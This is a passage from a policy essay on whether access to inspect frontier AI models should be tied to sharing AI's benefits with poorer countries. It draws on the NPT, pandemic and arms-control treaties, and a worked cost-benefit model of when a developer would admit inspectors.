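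| Money | A share of profits, foreign aid, a global fund | Recipients can spend it on what they need most | Shareholders or voters may object | Future payments, yes |

Lower prices in poor countries could make a real difference. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was 21 per cent of average income in a country at the upper limit of the World Bank's low-income group ($1,145 per person a year). But customers in rich countries could get the lower price by using software that disguises their location.

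Dennis and colleagues discuss sharing money through the Windfall Clause, under which developers would promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Profits are easier to promise before they exist, but shareholders may well resist giving them away once they do. The nearly empty Cali Fund shows the risk of relying on voluntary payments, and governments haven't been much more reliable. In 2023, only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid.

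### The case for tying benefits to inspection

Every state might be safer if all followed common rules, but each may prefer to stay out, especially if it thinks the rules would hold back its industry. Dennis and colleagues suggest making benefits conditional on joining agreements to reduce AI's risks. They say such "grand bargains" have succeeded in other fields, and give the example of a global AI agreement modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme to promote civilian nuclear technology.

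The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the best-known bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help are supposed to share equipment, materials and knowledge. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

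Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept its main promise, to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, fairly well. Almost every state has joined, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, left and then tested a weapon, and Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while it was a member.

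The nuclear powers have a weaker record of keeping their side of the bargain. The IAEA helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, but this work depends heavily on voluntary contributions. Exporting countries also restrict the most sensitive technology, such as equipment for enriching uranium. In 2008 they exempted India from a rule that had kept it out of most nuclear trade, so India received one of the main rewards for membership without ever having joined the treaty. The five recognised powers still have their weapons, although the world's total stockpile is much smaller than in the 1980s.

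The exchange probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but security guarantees and pressure from allies also helped. Sharing the technology also carried risks. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. AI can be misused in a similar way, so Dennis and colleagues would consider safety measures in any plan to share it.

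The NPT is a poor model for inspecting frontier AI, however, because it mainly requires inspections of states that don't have the weapons. The five nuclear powers don't have to admit inspectors, though all of them have volunteered some civilian sites. An AI version of the treaty would let inspectors look for secret training runs in Kenya or Brazil, in return for cheap access to American models. That might slow the spread of dangerous AI, but Kenya and Brazil would learn nothing about the American models from the inspections.

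The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better model for the United States and China than a trade of access for benefits. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites under the treaty, and each accepted this partly because it could check on the other. Access to a rival's models might be worth more to either government than any share of the profits.

### The case for keeping them apart

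Some legal scholars who have studied the Pandemic Agreement object to tying access to benefits at all. They argue that equity means taking account of people's different circumstances and needs, whereas a transaction rewards those with something to trade. A poor country with no outbreak has no virus sample to offer, but its people may need the vaccine just as badly.

They also doubt that such exchanges deliver much. In the three decades since the Convention on Biological Diversity, contracts for genetic resources have produced less money than their supporters expected. A separate treaty on crop seeds replaced one-to-one contracts with a common system for many countries, but it has also disappointed, especially given its running costs. They would therefore set up one system to give scientists and companies everywhere access to pathogens, and another to distribute vaccines and medicines fairly.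 Countries would contribute out of solidarity against a shared threat.

The fairness argument is even stronger for AI, because most countries have no frontier model to trade. Separation could also save time, since waiting for governments to agree how to share the benefits could delay inspections for years, as the missing annex has delayed the Pandemic Agreement. Research on safety agreements already keeps the two subjects somewhat separate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) leaves global inequality out of its review because the proposals it discusses don't directly apply to it, although it does consider how to give states incentives to take part.

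But relying on solidarity alone has also worked poorly. By March 2021 rich countries, with about 16 per cent of the world's people, had ordered about 70 per cent of that year's COVID-19 vaccine supply. And if verification access is separated from benefit-sharing, developers would still need a reason to admit inspectors.

Partly separating access from benefits would address much of both arguments. Member countries could require developers to accept inspections before selling there, which would give developers a reason to cooperate. Poorer countries would receive the findings and a share of any benefits according to need, even if they had nothing to offer in return. Governments could fund this through compulsory contributions, as developed countries do under the High Seas Treaty.

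### When would a holder agree?

A simple condition shows what any of these bargains has to achieve. A holder that acts only in its own interest will grant access if

G + P > qL + C

where G is its gain from granting access, P is the penalty it avoids, q is the added chance that inspection causes a leak, L is the loss from a leak, and C is the cost of testing, including any delay.

Suppose a developer expects to gain $40 million because cautious customers trust a tested model, and to avoid $20 million in lost business from public criticism. It thinks inspection adds a 2 per cent chance of a leak that would cost $5 billion, and that testing would cost $30 million. The left side comes to $60 million and the right side to $130 million:

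0.02 × 5,000 + 30 = 130

The developer refuses. The figures are invented, but they let readers compare the proposals. Each row below changes one thing about the original case. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Proposal | What changes | Gain plus penalty avoided | Expected leak loss plus costs | Does the developer agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | – | 60 | 130 | No |
| All members accept one test | C falls from 30 to 10 | 60 | 110 | No |
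| A public fund buys use of the models | G rises from 40 to 55 | 75 | 130 | No |
| Member countries close their markets to developers that refuse | P rises from 20 to 100 | 140 | 130 | Yes, narrowly |
| Refusal carries a 20 per cent chance of a fine of 600 | P rises from 20 to 140 | 180 | 130 | Yes |
| Inspectors use a secure enclave | q falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent; C rises from 30 to 45 | 60 | 55 | Yes, narrowly |
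| The developer must also give away benefits worth 50 | Costs rise by 50 | 60 | 180 | No |

The last row shows a risk of combining inspection with benefit-sharing. A developer that has to pay for the benefits as well as admit the inspectors has even more reason to refuse. The benefits would help only if someone else paid for them, or if refusing carried a large enough penalty.

Most of the proposals already described rely on the penalty. Trager and colleagues' import bans and Belfield's chip controls raise P. The Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues would raise G by paying developers for the use of their systems. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models changes little except the public pressure on those who refuse.

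Technical measures and bargains work best together. If inspectors used an enclave and all members accepted the result, testing might cost $25 million. The right side would then fall to $35 million, leaving the developer a comfortable margin.

A developer's home government would calculate the limit on q differently. With the original figures, q could be at most 0.6 per cent, or (40 + 20 − 30) ÷ 5,000. If the government valued a lost lead in cyber weapons at $50 billion, the limit would be 0.06 per cent. Some officials wouldn't put a price on that loss at all, so no bargain about markets would persuade them.

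The holder also has to believe that it will get what it was promised. In the enclave case, if it thought there was an even chance that the $40 million gain would never arrive, the left side would fall to $40 million, below the $55 million on the right, and the holder would refuse. Recipients need similar assurance. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around promised benefits could be worse off than before if the frontier state withdrew them.

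### Do countries need frontier models to benefit from AI?

The UN's current plans mostly keep benefits separate from inspection. At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework for AI risks with independent oversight, and said he had proposed a global fund to help countries develop their AI capacity (WAM, 2026). The UN also supports a network of 27 centres of excellence for the same purpose. Berliner Zeitung reports that the fund would seek about $3 billion in initial pledges, but that the summit's closing statement named no donors and there was no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

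Even a fully funded version would do little to make developers admit inspectors. If it spent a tenth of the $3 billion on using frontier models, and four developers shared the business equally at a 20 per cent profit margin, each would gain $15 million, which is the increase in G that the table shows was not enough.

The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief that also weakens the case for such an exchange. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that countries can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. The panel considers the effect of frontier models on national productivity still uncertain. It says that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It recommends that they choose technology to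 suit the problem, their resources and national priorities.

If the panel is right, a health ministry that wants a Swahili chatbot has little reason to accept a bad deal to use a closed model. This slightly strengthens poorer countries' bargaining position. But it also leaves the holders with less to offer in return for other states' cooperation, so a bargain modelled on the NPT would be harder to reach.

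Cyber defence is a likely exception. The best open models still lag behind closed ones in cyber abilities, and a bank may not be able to wait for them to catch up if an attacker already has the newest model. Open models also don't reduce the need to inspect closed ones. The panel itself wants effective safeguards on frontier models before and during their use.

Spreading AI more widely could also increase the dependence that benefit-sharing is supposed to reduce. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects that the UN's plans rely on private investment in infrastructure and so may strengthen the large technology companies that already dominate AI. Guterres's fund would have the same problem if it spent most of its money on those companies' cloud services. It could instead pay for staff who can test the models their governments buy,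 and for local data, which the panel says has the highest reuse value and currently attracts the least investment.
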